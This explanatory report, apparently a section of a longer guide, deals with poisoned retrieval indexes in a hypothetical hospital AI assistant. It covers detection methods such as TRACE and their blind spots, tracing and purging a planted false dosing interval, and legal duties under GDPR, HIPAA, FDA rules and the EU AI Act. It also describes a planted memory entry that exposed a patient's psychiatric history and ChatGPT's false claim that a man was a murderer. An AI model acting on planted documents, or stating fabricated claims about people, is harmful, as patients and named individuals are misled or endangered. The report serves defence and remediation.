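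Some answers cannot be traced this way because they match none of the planted claims. On MS-MARCO, five of the six models gave such answers to 25–48% of the attacked questions, though some answers may have been correct. The sixth, GPT-5-mini, declined to answer at least 88% of the time, so it gave few false answers to trace.

Cui and Liu also kept the retrieved chunks fixed and did not test whether deleting the marked words from the knowledge base and rebuilding the index would stop the false answer. Editing a chunk changes its embedding and so its rank, which means Northmere has to run the search again after any repair.

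### Looking for an answer that several documents share

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe a method that can start before anyone has noticed a suspicious answer. It measures how strongly each token in a retrieved document affects the model:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖

Here xᵢ is the embedding of one token, and P is the probability that the model will continue the document with y, the fixed phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The gradient ∇ with respect to xᵢ describes how log P responds to a tiny change in that embedding, and the double bars give the gradient's size.

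The method, TRACE, picks the five most influential tokens in each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps any phrase that recurs in enough documents. It then uses each of these phrases as y, repeats the measurement with the top three tokens, and raises an alarm if the same tokens recur across documents.

In the tests, the system retrieved five documents per question and the attacker had planted five. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE caught more than 90% of attacks in nearly all combinations of model and question set. At that setting, it also identified part of the attacker's intended answer in about 90% of cases on two question sets and more than 70% on the third. With a more balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of attacks across three of the six models and raised false alarms on 13% of clean searches.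 A stricter setting cut false alarms to about 8%.

TRACE detects agreement between passages, so it can also flag good medical sources, which agree with each other. In 17 clean searches selected because at least three passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. For Lind's question, however, the balanced setting could never raise an alarm, because it requires a phrase to recur in four documents and Northmere retrieves only three. If the reviewer lowered the threshold to two, the phrase most likely to trigger an alarm would be the correct "48 hours".

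Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the method on a single planted document, and they recommend it only as a first check. The method may help Northmere if someone uploads a batch of similar pages. It took about one second per question with two models and about nine seconds with a third. Like RevPRAG, it needs access to the model's internal values, so it rarely suits commercial models.

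### Finding who else received the answer

After identifying the planted chunk, the reviewer searches the log for every question that retrieved it. Suppose the page was in the index for 41 days and reached the model for 38 questions. The reviewer reads all 38 answers and finds 17 that recommended 12 hours. Staff can connect those 17 answers to 11 patients, four of whom are still waiting for their operations. Northmere contacts those four first and then checks the other seven for bleeding.

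If the log contains only questions and answers, the reviewer can run the old questions against the saved index. The result is an estimate because the model may answer differently the second time.

The reviewer should also examine everything else the same account added. The account's owner may not be responsible, since someone could have stolen the password or sent the page through the fax scanner that shares the folder.

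### What can remain after deletion

The false interval may already have spread beyond the page.

| Where it remains | Example at Northmere | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | The shared folder sends the page to the index again overnight | Remove it from the folder first |
| Copies and backups | A restored backup brings the page back | Search all copies, and record which backups contain it |
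| Cached answers | The assistant reuses a stored answer to a common question | Clear the stored answers to affected questions |
| Summaries | A digest for ward staff says "half a day" | Search by meaning as well as by exact words |
| Agent memory | The system saved Lind's exchange as an example | Delete every entry that relied on the page |
| Patient records | A doctor copied the interval into Tomas Reil's treatment plan | Ask the doctor to correct the plan |
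| Later publications | A journal article cites the false text | Remove the local copy and tell the journal |

Bixonimania is an example of the last row, because withdrawing the preprint would not have removed the sentence in *Cureus*.

A search by file hash finds only identical copies, so it would miss the digest. Some search software marks an entry as deleted but keeps it until the next rebuild. Cui and Liu warn that a short false passage left behind could take effect again after re-indexing or a small change in the question. Northmere should therefore rebuild the index before testing it.

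The reviewer then repeats all 38 questions and some reworded versions, several times each. The correct answer is 48 hours, with the surgical guideline among the sources. If the assistant still answers 12 hours and no retrieved document contains that figure, the reviewer checks the cache, the agent's memory and finally the model itself.

One sealed copy of the page should remain outside the searchable system, as evidence for any investigation.

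### Correcting a person's record

The false note about Tomas Reil's kidneys is personal data, so the law also governs its removal. Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organization to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Northmere would have to act as soon as it learned of the note, even if Reil never complained.

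Articles 16 and 17 let Reil request correction or erasure himself. The hospital normally has one month to respond, with up to two more for complex requests. He can also ask the hospital to stop using the note while it checks the facts. If the hospital corrects the data, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone to whom it disclosed them, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The log of who received the note is therefore useful for legal as well as medical reasons. The right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims, which may allow the hospital to keep the sealed copy.

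The GDPR's definition of a data breach includes unlawful alteration as well as disclosure. A false note in Reil's record could therefore count as a breach even if nobody outside the hospital saw it. The hospital has 72 hours from discovering a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell Reil if the risk to him is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification to the authority only when the risk is high, so a hospital should check which version applies.

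In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives patients the right to request amendments to their records. A hospital has 60 days to act and may extend that once by 30 days. It can refuse if the record is accurate and complete, but the patient may then add a statement of disagreement.

Under HIPAA, a hospital can amend a record by attaching or linking a correction to the false entry, without deleting the entry. This works for a person who reads the whole record, but a retrieval system may put the entry and its correction in different chunks and send the model only the false entry. Northmere should keep the false entry in the legal record and exclude it from the index.

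HIPAA's breach rule covers unpermitted acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information. It does not mention alteration, so a false note may be a security incident without requiring a breach notice. But if a hospital's system shows one patient's record to another person, the hospital must presume a breach unless it can demonstrate a low probability that the information was compromised. It must notify the patient within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, it must also notify the federal health department within the same period.

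The swapped memory entry showed Ada Quell's psychiatric history to Lind. An exception might apply to this disclosure because Lind works for the hospital, acted in good faith and did not pass the information on. The exception would not protect whoever planted the entry and used it to read Quell's record.

### The man ChatGPT called a murderer

A complaint from Norway shows how lawyers apply the accuracy rule to AI. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

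Nobody is known to have planted this story. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it was unclear where the accurate details came from or why ChatGPT invented the crime. The case is relevant because a hospital has the same duty to correct false personal data whether someone planted it or a model generated it.

The privacy organization noyb filed the complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. noyb (2025) argued that Article 5 requires accurate data, that the answer was false, and that OpenAI had therefore failed to take every reasonable step to prevent it. noyb also treated OpenAI's warning that answers may be inaccurate as an admission that the model cannot comply. A noyb lawyer said a "tiny" disclaimer "clearly isn't enough", according to an AFP report in Dawn (2025).

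The argument is weakest where it infers from a false answer that OpenAI failed to take reasonable steps. The complaint does not identify a step that OpenAI could have taken beforehand and didn't. The remedies requested from the authority are an order that OpenAI delete the answer and fine-tune the model, a restriction on the use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and a fine.

Whether such a correction is technically possible is also disputed. In an earlier noyb complaint about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after it gained web search, but noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system.

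noyb's page still lists the case as pending 20 months after filing. The Irish authority now leads the case, although noyb had argued that Norway's authority should handle it because OpenAI made its important decisions in the United States.

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has closed other complaints about AI without ruling on false answers. In one decision, it treated a complaint as amicably resolved after the company said it would filter the person's verified data out of future training (DPC, 2026). The company had not found the person's email address in its training data, and the person did not respond when the DPC asked whether the outcome was satisfactory.

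Northmere would have a harder time arguing that correction is impossible. It can find the note about Reil, delete it and test the result within a day, so a court would probably consider those steps reasonable.

### Security rules for medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates an assistant only if it counts as a medical device. US law excludes some software that supports clinicians from that category, if they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly. A text assistant for surgeons might therefore be exempt, while a system that retrieves similar X-rays to help interpret a new one probably would not be.

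Since 2023, the law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, along with a list of the device's software components. The FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity, which it reissued in June 2025, recommends ways to meet these requirements.

A knowledge base could easily fall outside this paperwork, because guidelines and patient notes are not software components. The manufacturer should include document uploads in its threat model, the analysis of how someone might attack the device. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices supports this approach. It lists data poisoning among the threats and describes it as injecting false or altered data, which could include documents in an index.

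### Does Article 15 of the EU AI Act cover a retrieval index?

The EU AI Act is less clear. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Providers must, where appropriate, address attacks that try to "manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)".

The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and adding a page to Northmere's retrieval index changes no parameters. The hospital could therefore argue that the clause on data poisoning doesn't apply to the orvexaban page, even though researchers call such attacks poisoning.

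Other parts of the article may still apply:

| Wording in Article 15 | Why it could cover the orvexaban page | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs designed to make the model err | The page becomes part of the model's input when the system retrieves it | The clause gives adversarial examples as its label, and the model may be summarizing a false source correctly |
| Attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities | The page changes the answer through an unreviewed upload route | A staff member with a valid account may not be an unauthorised third party |
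| Errors or faults in the system or its environment | A false page is a fault in the system's sources, whoever added it | The system must be only "as resilient as possible" |

The rule on unauthorised third parties is the strongest basis for covering an outside attacker, because it concerns the effect on the system's outputs, however the attacker achieved it. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, also supports this reading. According to the recital, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, attackers can exploit weaknesses in a system's "digital assets" as well as its training data. An index is plausibly such an asset. The general rule on errors and faults may fit a dishonest employee better.

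*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both requirements as resilience against disruptions to performance, which is consistent with applying them to the index. An agent's memory might also come under a separate rule for systems that continue to learn, which requires providers to control feedback loops in which biased outputs affect later inputs. However, it is debatable whether saving an example counts as learning.

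No authority has had to settle these questions, because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed in July and now in force, postponed the application of Article 15 without changing its wording. Listed uses, including emergency patient triage, must comply from 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028.

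A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which could affect a public hospital with an old AI assistant.

The amendment also lets some products meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. This will not help most medical AI, because that act excludes products covered by the medical device regulations. Technical standards could eventually specify what a provider must do about an index. However, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Until there is one for cybersecurity, a hospital buying an assistant can use the contract to require the supplier to protect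 the index and the agent's memory.
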